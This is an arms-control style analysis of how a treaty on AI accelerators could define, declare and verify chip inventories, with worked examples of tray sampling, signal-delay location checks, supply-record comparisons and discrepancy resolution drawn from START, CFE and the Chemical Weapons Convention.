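The Huawei system is 16 times the size of the GB200 system when counted in racks, just over five times when counted in packages, and less than three times when counted in servers.

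Nvidia announced its Vera Rubin rack in March 2025 as the NVL144, counting dies, but presented it in January 2026 as the NVL72, counting packages. A country with 1,000 of these racks could honestly declare either 144,000 accelerators or 72,000. Similarly, an intelligence estimate of a million Ascend dies would match a declaration of 500,000 packages if every die went into a 910C, which holds two. If some dies went into the single-die 910B, the declared number should be higher.

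The package is the best unit to count, because technicians can take a tray out of a rack or rearrange servers, but they cannot divide a package into two working accelerators. The United States Department of State's *START Treaty* has a similar rule for missiles stored in stages, counting the first stage as the whole missile. A package could likewise count as one accelerator even before anyone mounts it on a board.

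An accelerator package is harder to see than a rocket stage because it sits under a cooling plate inside a closed tray, so the form should give the serial number of the tray as well as those of the packages in it. The form also needs a separate line for finished dies at packaging plants, because a party could otherwise stockpile dies without declaring any accelerators.

The parties would also have to agree on when a new accelerator starts to count. Under START, a missile counted from the day it first left its factory. An accelerator passes through several factories, which make the dies, package them, mount the packages on boards and assemble the servers. If the package is the unit, counting should start when it leaves the packaging plant. Many packaging plants are in Taiwan, so an American or Chinese declaration would usually show a new accelerator as an import.

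### An agreed list of models

START named 18 existing missile types, six American and 12 Soviet. CFE also listed existing types, but it defined each category by physical features too. According to the Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1990), a tracked battle tank weighs at least 16.5 tonnes and has a gun of at least 75 millimeters. The parties could update the lists without amending the treaty. Under the *Protocol on Notification and Exchange of Information*, they could also change the form itself as a minor technical matter.

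A declaration of accelerators would need both a list of models and a definition, because a list alone would miss new models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, but they note that current AI chips have unusually large amounts of fast memory and special components for multiplying matrices. A definition based on these features could require a party to declare a new model before the other side had agreed to list it.

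The entry for each model would give its names, dimensions, markings, number of dies and computing speed. Speed should appear only on this list, so a company would report just how many packages of, say, model 4 it had. Anyone who wanted the total computing power could multiply that number by the listed speed, as START's parties multiplied the number of SS-18s by ten to count their warheads. The parties could check the list at exhibitions like those held under START.

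START also had a useful rule for variants. If a heavy bomber carried long-range nuclear cruise missiles, all bombers of its type counted as carrying them, except any that inspectors could tell apart. Nvidia's H800, made for the Chinese market, differs from the H100 mainly in its slower connections to other chips. Under START's rule, the H800 would have its own line in the declaration only if the other party could distinguish it from an H100. Telling the chips apart would be harder than with bombers, because the difference is inside the chip.

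A declaration should count accelerators regardless of how their owners use them. Once a country had tested one missile of a type as a weapon, START treated every missile of that type as a weapon. An accelerator in a weather-forecasting center should likewise count, because its owner could start using it for AI without changing the hardware.

### Place

CFE's coordinates, accurate to about 300 meters, would identify a data center campus but might not distinguish two buildings on it. The INF Treaty's precision of about 30 meters usually would. The extra precision would reveal little, because the largest data centers are hard to hide and their owners often announce them. The contents of each hall are more sensitive than its location.

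Each site, building and hall should have a permanent number, as units and sites did under CFE. Similarly, according to the US State Department, a START party with a test range made up of several separate areas gave one reference point for the whole range and another for each small area. Baker suggests that owners could also declare the function of each room, so that inspectors would know which rooms should have no chips.

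START's site diagrams showed the structures large enough to hold the declared items, but accelerators fit into almost any building. A more useful test is whether a hall has enough power and cooling to run them. A GB200 rack draws about 120 kilowatts, roughly as much as 100 American homes. But accelerators in storage need neither power nor cooling, so a diagram could not rule out that some were stored in even a small room.

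The form must therefore cover more than data centers. The United States Department of State's *Definitions Annex* for START counts production, repair, storage and elimination sites, and even places where missiles are on display, as "facilities." The equivalents for accelerators are packaging plants, server factories, distributors' warehouses, repair shops and recycling plants.

Many companies lease data center space. Suppose a landlord leases one hall to a cloud company and another to a bank. The landlord knows how much power each tenant uses but may not know how many accelerators either has. Each tenant should report the accelerators in its own hall, and the landlord should report the list of tenants. If the bank stores 500 accelerators in the cloud company's hall, they should appear in that hall's total with the bank's record number. CFE's *Annex on the Format for the Exchange of Information*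 used this method for equipment at one site that belonged to a unit based at another.

### Owner, operator and user

Under CFE, each state declared its own forces in the treaty's area, including those "stationed" on another party's territory, for which it also named the host country. An American tank in Germany therefore appeared once, in the American declaration. The form did not need separate fields for the tank's owner, operator and user, because all three were normally the US Army.

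Suppose an Irish finance company owns 10,000 accelerators in a Malaysian data center, an American cloud company operates them, and a Chinese company rents 2,000 of them. Baker would make Malaysia declare them, because they are on its territory. Scher and colleagues also make each party responsible for the chips within its jurisdiction. The host government can best enforce the rules, because it can send officials into the building. But if only the United States and China had joined the treaty, neither would have to declare these accelerators, even though companies from both countries depended on them.

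A treaty with few members should therefore combine the two approaches. A party would declare every accelerator on its territory and any that its companies operate in countries outside the treaty. In the example, the United States would declare all 10,000, naming Malaysia as the host and Ireland as the owner's country. Inspectors would still need Malaysia's permission to visit. If the accelerators were in Virginia and belonged to a Chinese company, the United States would declare them and China would list them in a note, outside its total, so the two governments could compare figures.

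The opposite case, in which accelerators stay at home and the user is abroad, has no good parallel among tanks. A company in Singapore can use accelerators in Virginia over the internet. Such accelerators should be counted where they are located. If the company rents 5,000 of them, they stay in the American total, and the user field shows 5,000 rented to a user in Singapore. If Singapore also added them to its own total, the combined figure would count them twice.

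Rentals can last only a few hours, so a quarterly form could not list every user. It might name the country of each customer that has reserved more than 1,000 accelerators for at least 30 days and label the rest "shared." A customer could stay below the threshold by splitting its order among subsidiaries, unless the operator had to add up orders by ultimate parent company. Scher and colleagues would let countries outside their agreement rent chips in member countries, but say members could ban such rentals if necessary. A ban would be hard to enforce without a record of the users.

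### Status

A form for declaring accelerators would need status labels like those in the CFE Treaty. The treaty exempted most of the labeled equipment from its limits, but nearly all accelerators should stay in the total.

| Status | How it should count |
|---|---|
| Installed | In its declared hall, even if switched off |
| Spare | At the data center that keeps it for replacements |
| Stored | At the warehouse |
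| In transit | In the sender's total until the recipient confirms delivery |
| Returned for repair | In the owner's total for up to 60 days, then as a transfer |
| Retired | In the owner's total until its destruction |
| Awaiting export | In the total, on a separate line |

A declaration should include retired accelerators because many still work and their owners can sell them. Scher and colleagues would treat even broken chips as working until their coalition's technical body had certified their destruction, and owners could not salvage parts without permission. Without the certification rule, a party could write off thousands of working chips as broken, though the rule seems strict for a single burned-out accelerator.

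START sometimes counted containers instead of their contents, as the INF Treaty had done with launch canisters. A missile temporarily removed from its launcher still counted as being inside. A similar rule that presumed 72 accelerators in every GB200 rack could count some of them twice. If a technician sends a tray with four accelerators to a repair shop, and the data center declares 72 while the shop declares four, the declarations total 76 accelerators when only 72 exist. The parties should therefore count each package where it is and report the empty slots in the rack.

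Repairs also complicate the identifiers. A manufacturer may keep a faulty accelerator and send back a different one. The owner's total stays the same, but the serial number on the list has to change.

Accelerators awaiting export need to be easy to distinguish from those in domestic use. CFE let parties keep tanks and other equipment for export at no more than ten declared sites, where it had to be distinguishable from equipment that counted toward the limits. Any other equipment for export had to be kept away from declared sites. CFE also did not count equipment passing through the treaty's area to a destination outside it, as long as it left within seven days. A similar rule would keep accelerators in ordinary air transit out of the declaration. The seven days should cover an accelerator's total time in the country, including return visits, so that a trader could not use the exemption to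 keep a permanent stock.

### Small sites

A form that covered every accelerator in every office would be unmanageable, and Scher and colleagues expect trouble enforcing even their limit of 16 H100-equivalents. They think intelligence services could probably find data centers with as few as about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000 and think those with fewer than 100 might be quite difficult to find.

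If the parties required a full entry only for sites with at least 1,000 accelerators, a government could put 999 at each of 50 sites and leave 49,950 off the list. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could carry out a large training run by sharing the work. They expect a government evading a ban to try this, and conclude that inspectors may have to monitor relatively small data centers.

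The minimum should therefore limit the detail an owner reports, without removing any accelerators from the total. CFE did this for the armored personnel carriers of internal security forces, which parties reported only as regional totals. An owner with several sites below 1,000 accelerators could report one total for each region, so the 49,950 accelerators would appear in the national total without addresses. Only owners with fewer than 16 accelerators altogether would report nothing. A government could still hide 150,000 accelerators by spreading them among 10,000 such owners, but it would have to involve thousands of people and could not easily use the accelerators together.

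The parties would also need a rule for when to count several sites as one. Scher and colleagues count chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, work together on a task, or are connected at more than 25 gigabits per second. The agreed list could also set a different minimum number for each accelerator model, because 999 new accelerators can do far more than 999 old ones.

For the first declaration, the parties could start with the largest sites. Scher and colleagues suggest a possible schedule of ten days for data centers above 100,000 H100-equivalents and another 30 days for those above 10,000. Staggering the deadlines would give inspectors time to prepare, but also give a dishonest government more time to hide its smaller clusters.

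### Effective dates and notices

START's six-monthly updates would be too slow. xAI says that in 2024 it built a data center in Memphis with 100,000 Nvidia accelerators in 122 days, then doubled the number in another 92. An accelerator installed the day after one effective date would not appear until the next update, which could arrive seven months later. By then, a company could have built a data center of that size and doubled it. Scher and colleagues require a new register at least every 90 days. If companies had 30 days to compile their figures, the longest delay would be about four months.

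All sites should report their holdings as of the same moment, such as midnight Greenwich time on the last day of each quarter. Otherwise, two sites could both count an accelerator that moved between them.

Notices would have to report changes between updates. At a data center with 120,000 accelerators, CFE's 10 percent rule would allow 11,999 more to arrive without a notice. The trigger could instead be 10 percent or 5,000 accelerators, whichever is smaller. The Memphis data center added about 1,090 a day during its second phase, so this trigger would have required a notice roughly every five days.

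A new hall has no earlier total to calculate a percentage from, so its owner should announce it at least 30 days before the first accelerators arrive, as START required for new facilities. START also counted a missile silo once workers had poured its concrete or 12 months after they started digging, whichever came first, so the other side learned of it before it held a missile. Companies can fill a data center faster than they can build one, so declaring empty halls would give a similar warning.

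Transfers need their own notices, because moving accelerators between sites does not change the national total. Scher and colleagues would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval for every transfer, except in emergencies. This rule suits a system meant to stop unauthorized transfers. If the aim is only to keep an accurate count, START's deadline of 48 hours after arrival would be enough for large shipments, and companies could report small ones in the quarterly update.

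### Legal powers and confidentiality

Defense ministries could compile most of the START and CFE declarations from their own records, but private companies own most accelerators. A government would therefore need a law that required owners, operators and landlords to report, allowed officials to audit their records, and punished false reports. The law would have to override confidentiality clauses in customer contracts and give the government separate authority to share the data with a foreign rival.

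The Chemical Weapons Convention, which also covers private industry, offers a precedent. Scher and colleagues point out that the United States used a 1998 law and Commerce Department regulations to make American companies comply with it. The department's export controls would not be enough for accelerators, because most of those in American data centers are not exports.

China could also submit a false declaration without knowing it. A Chinese company that declared smuggled Nvidia accelerators would be admitting to the US government that it had bought them, so it might lie to its own government to protect its supplier. The United States might have to promise not to punish companies or their suppliers on the basis of declared data.

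The parties could publish national totals by model without revealing much about any one company. Coordinates, hall numbers, serial numbers and owners' names should go only to the other party. START's confidentiality rule for coordinates and site diagrams would suit these fields, since it let each government share that information with officials who needed it for their work. The government that collected customers' names and contracts could keep them and tell the other party only each customer's country. Even totals for individual sites could be commercially sensitive, because a competitor could see every three months how quickly a company was expanding.

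Military and intelligence agencies would probably resist a full declaration of their data centers. Scher and colleagues would allow less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, but still require them. If the form let these agencies report only regional totals, a government could hide the locations of civilian accelerators by reclassifying them as military or intelligence holdings. The parties would need to limit how many accelerators a government could report this way.

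### An invented declaration

Suppose a country has only one model of accelerator, listed as model 4, with two dies in each package. At the end of March it declared 200,000 accelerators. The table shows the changes in the following quarter. Retired accelerators are removed from the total when their owners report their destruction.

| Change | Accelerators |
|---|---|
| Total on March 31 | 200,000 |
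| Received | +30,000 |
| Transferred out | −4,000 |
| Retired and reported destroyed | −1,500 |
| Book total on June 30 | 224,500 |

The country also has to say where they are. One of its data centers might have the following entry.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | 4 |
| Quantity | 80,000 packages |
| Identifiers | Separate list of 80,000 serial numbers, with the tray that holds each package |
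| Place | Site 12, building 2, halls 1 to 4, with coordinates to the nearest second |
| Owner | Finance company in another country |
| Operator | Domestic cloud company |
| Users | 30,000 reserved by a foreign customer; the rest shared |
| Status | 79,200 installed and 800 spare |
| Dates | Correct at midnight on June 30; due by July 30 |

The country has two other site entries. Adding the three together gives a second total for the same date.

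| Site | Accelerators |
|---|---|
| First data center | 120,000 |
| Second data center | 80,000 |
| Warehouse | 23,900 |
| Total of site entries | 223,900 |

The book total comes from records of purchases, transfers and destruction, and the site total comes from the operators of the three sites. The two totals should be equal, but the book total is 600 accelerators (about 0.3 percent) higher. Either figure could be wrong, and the declaration alone does not show which.

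## Checking an accelerator declaration and settling discrepancies

The gap of 600 in the hypothetical declaration could have come from a bookkeeping mistake or from hidden accelerators. To find out which, another government would first check the entries for the declared sites, then look for accelerators the country had left out.

### Inspecting one hall

The declaration lists 79,200 accelerators installed in four halls at Site 12. If the halls are the same size and use racks like Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, each hall has 275 racks. Those racks contain 4,950 trays of four accelerators, or 19,800 accelerators per hall.

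Inspectors would arrive at short notice, as they did under the arms control treaties, and choose one hall to check. The operator would have to stop moving equipment while they worked. New START restricted vehicles large enough to hold a missile, but an accelerator fits in a backpack, so guards at the exits would have to search bags as well as trucks. Inspectors could also leave cameras recording between visits. Scher and Thiergart suggest continuous video and perimeter controls if a country could move chips out and use them elsewhere between routine visits.

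Counting 275 racks is quick and would expose an undeclared row, but a rack can contain empty trays. The inspectors therefore choose trays at random for the operator's technicians to switch off and open. Scher and Thiergart propose looking for a random sample of the chips on the register. That would expose missing accelerators but not undeclared ones. If the hall had 25,000 accelerators instead of 19,800, every accelerator on the register could still be in its place. Inspectors should also pick trays in the hall and look up their serial numbers in the declaration.

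Reading the printed numbers is slow because each package sits under a cooling plate. Inspectors can also identify a chip electronically if it contains a private key, a secret number unique to that chip, as the H100 does. The inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the inspector uses the manufacturer's records to match the signature to a serial number. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would protect their keys from the most capable governments. A government that extracted a key could use another device to sign in place of a missing accelerator, so inspectors would still have to remove some cooling plates and compare the printed numbers with the electronic ones.

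The table applies the sampling formula for missile bases to the hall's 4,950 trays. Fifty false trays could conceal that 200 accelerators are missing, and five could conceal that 20 are.

| Trays opened | Chance of finding a false tray if 50 are false | Chance if five are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64 percent | 10 percent |
| 300 | 96 percent | 27 percent |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9 percent | 68 percent |

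If each tray takes 20 minutes, opening 300 takes 100 hours. Four pairs of inspectors could finish in 25 hours, within the 48 hours that CFE allowed. The operator would lose the use of only a few trays at a time.

### Checking locations by signal delay

An owner could move accelerators between visits, so inspectors would want to check locations remotely. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommends timing signals rather than relying on GPS, which a cheater can fake for about $200.

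A server at a known location sends the accelerator a random number and times the signed reply. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways. If the reply takes t milliseconds, the accelerator's distance from the server is therefore

d ≤ 100 × t kilometers.

An accelerator that replies in four milliseconds is within 400 kilometers of the computer that queried it. Its owner can delay the reply, but that only enlarges the area where the accelerator could be.

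Slow internet routes enlarge the circle too. A signal takes about 356 milliseconds to travel from Seoul to Shanghai and back, roughly as long as the round trip from Seoul to Bratislava, which is nine times farther away. With a delay that long, the accelerator could be anywhere on Earth. The servers must therefore be close to the declared sites and have fast connections. IAPS estimates that such methods are accurate to within roughly 10 to 1,000 kilometers, depending on the technique. That could be enough to show that an accelerator declared in Virginia was not in Shanghai, but not to identify the hall it was in.

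A government could also cheat. If the calculation assumed ordinary internet speeds instead of the physical limit, a private fiber line could make an accelerator seem closer to the server than it was. Hackers could take over the servers and falsify the response times. A device at the declared site could use an extracted key to answer for an accelerator somewhere else. Accelerators in storage would not respond at all.

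IAPS nevertheless thinks a software-only system could help catch chip smugglers and would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Scher and Thiergart, who had governments in mind, wrote in November 2024 that secure location checks were at least two years away. For a treaty, these checks are best used to decide where to send inspectors, for example to a site where several hundred accelerators have stopped responding.

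### Comparing declared stocks with supply

A visit to site 12 would not reveal accelerators in an unlisted building, so governments also need a separate count of how many accelerators exist. If Nvidia supplied the serial number of every accelerator it had sold, inspectors could cross off those that a treaty party had declared, those in countries outside the treaty, and those that owners had destroyed. The rest would be unaccounted for. Scher and Thiergart prefer this approach to searching for secret data centers, partly because fewer than 20 plants fabricate the most advanced chips.

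Without such a list, outsiders have to estimate. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, starts with Nvidia's quarterly revenue, divides it among chip models, and uses prices to work out the number sold. If a model earned $9 billion, Nvidia sold 300,000 at a price of $30,000 each, or about 333,000 at $27,000. Epoch AI checks its results against Nvidia's statement that it had shipped four million Hopper accelerators (the generation that includes the H100) and three million of the newer Blackwells through October 2025.

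These estimates can be far off. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected an error in how it handled Oracle's Nvidia chips. The error had inflated its worldwide total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent.

The table gives estimates from Epoch AI's *AI chips*, *Geopolitics of AI* and *Diversion and resale* (2026), and from a report by the Center for a New American Security, CNAS (2025).

| Quantity | Estimate | Method |
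|---|---|---|
| Google TPUs shipped by Broadcom, third quarter of 2026 | About 800,000, equal to two million H100s | Financial reports and company disclosures |
| Share of AI computing power delivered since 2022 | United States 72 percent, China about 10 percent | Customs records and Chinese production |
| Huawei's output of computing power in 2026 | Less than 4 percent of Nvidia's | Forecast of chip performance and production limits |
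| Chips smuggled into China in 2024 | About 140,000 (10,000 to several hundred thousand) | Extrapolation from known cases |
| Computing power smuggled into China through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents (290,000 to 1.6 million) | Known cases, and the number and sales of black-market dealers |

For the last estimate, Epoch AI added up smuggling allegations from indictments and news reports, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Nobody knows how much smuggling investigators detect, so Epoch considered detection rates from 10 to 80 percent. Before other adjustments, the total would be about three million at 10 percent and about 375,000 at 80 percent.

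Epoch made a second estimate by multiplying the number of dealers in China by their likely sales. The median was about 700,000, compared with 530,000 for the first method. That agreement is somewhat reassuring, although some cases appear in the evidence for both. Declarations of 400,000 and 1.4 million smuggled H100-equivalents would both fall within Epoch's range. Inspectors could therefore use the estimates to challenge an absurdly low declaration, but not to confirm that a declaration was honest.

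Records for a single company can reveal more. According to press reports quoted by Epoch, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, but when Nvidia catalogued the company's sites, it found servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000. Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of the other 50,000 went to China. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Megaspeed's complex ownership may have ties to China. A treaty inspector could ask the company to account for each missing GPU by serial number.

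### Chips and memory made in China

China's own production is harder to check because no foreign company has sales records for it. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all of them for Ascend chips, it could make tens of millions of dies a year.

But an Ascend accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory, which China has trouble making. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2028 and to get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Together, these estimates imply that Huawei would produce about 1 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. Even if Huawei also smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would reach only about 11 percent.

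The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also gives a pessimistic forecast for Huawei, arguing that its output would be less than half of Nvidia's even if it increased production a hundredfold by 2027. SemiAnalysis's figure is compatible with these forecasts because it is for dies, many of which could sit unused for lack of memory.

Inspectors should therefore count both. Suppose each accelerator needs eight stacks of memory, and a country makes or imports 800,000 stacks in a year. It can assemble at most 100,000 accelerators. If it declares 90,000 new accelerators and 40,000 unused stacks, another 40,000 stacks are unaccounted for, enough for 5,000 accelerators.

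Estimating demand is less useful for checking a declaration. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that business customers account for about 50,000 H100-equivalents, or 21 percent of the computing power that China uses to run AI models. That implies about 240,000 H100-equivalents for running models, while Epoch's smuggling report implies that China has around two million in total. Model training and idle chips could explain much of the difference, but so could errors in either estimate.

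### Power and satellite images

Large data centers are hard to hide because they need conspicuous cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes how researchers estimate a site's capacity from permits, hardware specifications and satellite images of chillers. They have used a similar method in China, where Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists Huawei's data center at Horinger, Inner Mongolia, as having 170 megawatts of power for computing equipment and about 81,000 H100-equivalents.

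If China declared 20,000 accelerators at Horinger, the United States would have good reason to ask what used the rest of the power. Smaller differences would not show up in the power draw. The 1,100 racks at site 12, at 120 kilowatts each, would draw 132 megawatts. An undeclared hall would add 33 megawatts, but another 600 accelerators would add only one megawatt.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one tool among several. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats them as a supplement to stronger methods, including interviews with staff and programs that protect and reward whistleblowers. A technician who has installed racks in an unlisted building can report things that satellite images of its chillers would not show. Whether anyone comes forward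 depends on how many people know about the building and how loyal they are.

### Why exporters and importers disagree

The OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, has long compared suppliers' and recipients' figures. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declare how much of each listed industrial chemical they exported to and imported from every other country in the past year. The OPCW asks both governments to explain any difference above a set threshold, which is 30 tonnes for the least restricted chemicals.

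Governments' figures for transfers of chemicals covered by the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) often differ. The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) found that, for 2019, the figures did not match for 581 of the 817 reported transfers above the thresholds, or 71 percent. The discrepancies involved 92 countries, and the rates for earlier years were similar.

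Many discrepancies have mundane causes. OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) mentions officials who confuse liters with kilograms, or who write "1,500 tonnes" when they mean 1.5 tonnes. Some exporters name a country that the shipment only passed through. A government may also be unaware of shipments through its own free-trade zones. If it counts only companies that export more than a tonne, it misses smaller exports that together exceed the threshold. Governments also compile their figures from different records. In a questionnaire, OPCW (2017) asked them whether they used data from companies, customs officials, licenses or end users.

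A shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January causes two discrepancies, because the exporter declares it in the first year and the importer in the second. The OPCW subtracts the shipment from both discrepancies without asking either government to amend its declaration.

In a harder example from the guidance, one country declares exporting 55 tonnes of a chemical to another, which declares importing 20. The exporter checks its records and finds that 20 of the 55 tonnes were a different chemical. That reduces the discrepancy from 35 tonnes to 15, which is below the threshold, so the OPCW stops pursuing it. A government may also reply that it has checked its figures and found no error, which leaves the discrepancy unexplained.

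An accelerator treaty would avoid some of these problems by using serial numbers and a single effective date. But the chemical record suggests that mismatches would be common at first even if everyone was honest, and that the parties should ask about a mismatch before accusing anyone of cheating.

The size of a mismatch also matters. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this consistent with the smuggling of about $3 billion worth of chips. Transit through a free-trade zone could produce a similar pattern, but a sixfold difference deserves investigation. China's customs data revealed the gap, so an importer's records can reveal trade that the exporter's records omit. A comparison would have found nothing if both governments had left the shipments out.

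### Explaining the 600

Suppose the other party asks about the 600 accelerators, and the country goes through its shipping and repair records.

A truck left the warehouse with 420 accelerators on June 29 and reached the first data center on July 2. The warehouse had already removed them from its total, and the data center had not yet added them, so both totals omitted them on June 30. The form's rules required the warehouse to keep counting them until the data center confirmed delivery.

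The first data center had also sent 130 faulty accelerators to the manufacturer in mid-June and removed them from its total, but it should have kept counting them for up to 60 days. The manufacturer's receipts list the same 130 serial numbers.

| | Book total | Site total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| As declared | 224,500 | 223,900 | 600 |
| After adding the 420 in transit | 224,500 | 224,320 | 180 |
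| After adding the 130 returned for repair | 224,500 | 224,450 | 50 |

According to the warehouse's records, the other 50 were delivered in May, but nobody can find them. Someone may have scrapped them without reporting it, stolen them, or signed for a crate that was never full. Or the government may have moved them to a secret site.

Fifty accelerators are about 0.02 percent of the country's total. Governments that cooperate closely can have a similarly small discrepancy. By the end of 2024, China had declared 153,677 chemical weapons that Japan had abandoned on its territory, while Japan had declared 153,665, according to OPCW (2025). The two governments continued destroying the weapons together despite the difference of 12.

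### From a query to a public finding

Countries should agree on how to handle discrepancies when they write the treaty, before anyone has a reason to delay. The table gives a possible timetable for the 600 accelerators after the country submits its declaration on July 30.

| Step | What happens | Treaty precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Query | By August 14, the other party identifies the totals that disagree | START's queries about sites with similar coordinates |
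| Dated answer | By August 29, the country explains the 420 and the 130 and supplies records | START's 15-day limit for answering those queries |
| Correction | The country amends its site totals and leaves the 50 open | The START commission's correction of the launcher count at Malmstrom |
| Visit | In September, inspectors search the warehouse and examine its delivery records | CFE inspectors' right to follow missing equipment to another location |
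| Commission | In October, the parties discuss any evidence they still dispute | START's Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission |
| Public finding | By December 31, either party may publish its conclusion | The State Department's 2023 report that it could not certify Russia's compliance with New START |

The visit should be a routine right. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members request challenge inspections if they suspect a violation, but none did in 2024, when the OPCW carried out 200 routine inspections of industrial sites. Requesting a challenge inspection is an accusation, which a government might not want to make over 50 accelerators.

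If the parties disagree about what counts, as they did over Soviet naval tanks in 1991, they should go straight to the commission.

A country could also refuse the visit, as North Korea refused the IAEA's special inspection in 1993. Baker and colleagues point out that a treaty can define a refusal as a violation in itself, and that other governments may presume the country is hiding something worse. The commission also needs a deadline, because a body that decides by consensus can discuss a question indefinitely. After the deadline, each party could publish the number of missing accelerators and its view of the explanation, without naming the sites or companies.

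### How large a discrepancy to tolerate

Governments would waste much of their time if they referred every missing accelerator to the commission. They could set a tolerance, such as 0.1 percent of the total, and handle any discrepancy below it through queries and corrections. For the invented country, the tolerance would be about 225 accelerators, so the discrepancy of 50 would not go to the commission unless the other party had additional evidence.

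A tolerance should depend on what someone could do with the missing equipment. If each accelerator is equivalent to an H100 and runs at half its peak speed, 225 of them would need about 100 days to perform 10²⁴ operations, the threshold at which Scher and colleagues would ban a training run. With 4,000 accelerators, it would take less than six days.

A government could remove 4,000 accelerators over five years by taking 200 each quarter, an amount below the tolerance. This would work if the parties lowered the book total to match the site total after each declaration, because that would erase each quarter's shortfall from the record. They should instead carry unexplained differences forward and add them up.

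Honest mistakes partly cancel out, because some make the book total too high and others make it too low. If they vary from quarter to quarter with a standard deviation of 100, the standard deviation of their sum after n quarters is

100 × √n.

If the errors in a company's quarterly count have a standard deviation of 100 accelerators, the cumulative error after 20 quarters has a standard deviation of about 447. A loss of 200 accelerators in one quarter is two standard deviations and could easily be a mistake. The same loss every quarter adds up to 4,000, or about nine standard deviations, which chance could hardly explain. This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and equally likely in either direction. A company that always forgets to report scrapped accelerators would also accumulate a large discrepancy, but inspectors should want to find that too.

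Serial numbers make it easier to keep old cases open. The numbers of the 50 missing accelerators should stay on a list, so that if one turns up at another site years later, inspectors can ask how it got there. The tolerance should also apply to the country's total, because a government allowed 50 missing accelerators at each of 100 sites could hide 5,000.

A tolerance set as a fixed percentage would allow larger discrepancies in computing power as stocks grew and chips improved. The computing power of newly sold AI chips is doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI, and the average TPU that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 was equal to about two and a half H100s. The parties could express the tolerance in H100-equivalents and review it every year, though ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* notes that this unit ignores differences in memory and software.

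### Objections to a declared inventory

Governments may worry that a list of data centers would help an enemy bomb or spy on them. For the largest sites, the list would add little, since Epoch publishes annotated satellite pictures of many of them. The United States and the Soviet Union also exchanged the coordinates of their missile bases when each was the other's most likely target. But the objection is stronger for warehouses, small military data centers and the database itself, which would be valuable to hackers.

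Cryptography could reduce that risk. A party could withhold each hall's list of serial numbers and give the other side only a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the list that would no longer match if anyone altered it. When inspectors chose a hall, the party would reveal that hall's list, and the inspectors would check it against the fingerprint. The other side could not compare unrevealed serial numbers with suppliers' records, so the parties might use fingerprints only for their most sensitive sites.

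Accelerators may be too small and numerous to inspect like missiles, but inspectors can sample them. The number of trays they need to open depends mainly on the proportion that are falsely declared. If 1 percent are, opening 300 at random gives about a 95 percent chance of finding one, whether there are 5,000 trays or 500,000. However, 1 percent of 500,000 trays is 5,000 trays, or 20,000 accelerators. As the stock grows, inspectors would have to open more trays every year to detect the same number of missing accelerators. They would also need supply records, and would have to accept that they might miss a few hundred accelerators.

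Companies would object that inspectors could learn trade secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls this the transparency-security tradeoff and considers it the central political problem for some AI agreements. The tradeoff is milder for an inventory than for rules about how developers train models, because inspectors do not need to see any code, data or model to count accelerators. The operator's technicians can handle the equipment and cover network cables, as New START's hosts covered warheads before inspectors counted them. Inspectors would still learn something about a hall's layout and cooling. Harack and colleagues also advise governments to keep AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, so that a visit to one does not expose the other.

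A harder objection to answer is that the United States could not check China's domestic production against an outside supplier's records. American officials would depend on Huawei and its suppliers for figures on Ascend processors. China could give inspectors access to the plants that package Ascend chips and let them record each serial number at the exit, as American monitors counted missiles leaving Votkinsk. It could also declare its production and imports of memory. In return, the United States would have to offer similar access to American suppliers' records.

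Inspectors could not count Ascend processors that left the plants before monitoring began. They would have to rely on old factory records, which a government could falsify, and on estimates of how many dies and how much memory the factories had. The uncertainty would matter less over time if production kept growing and old accelerators wore out. In the first years of a treaty, though, China could hide part of its existing stock with less risk than the United States could.
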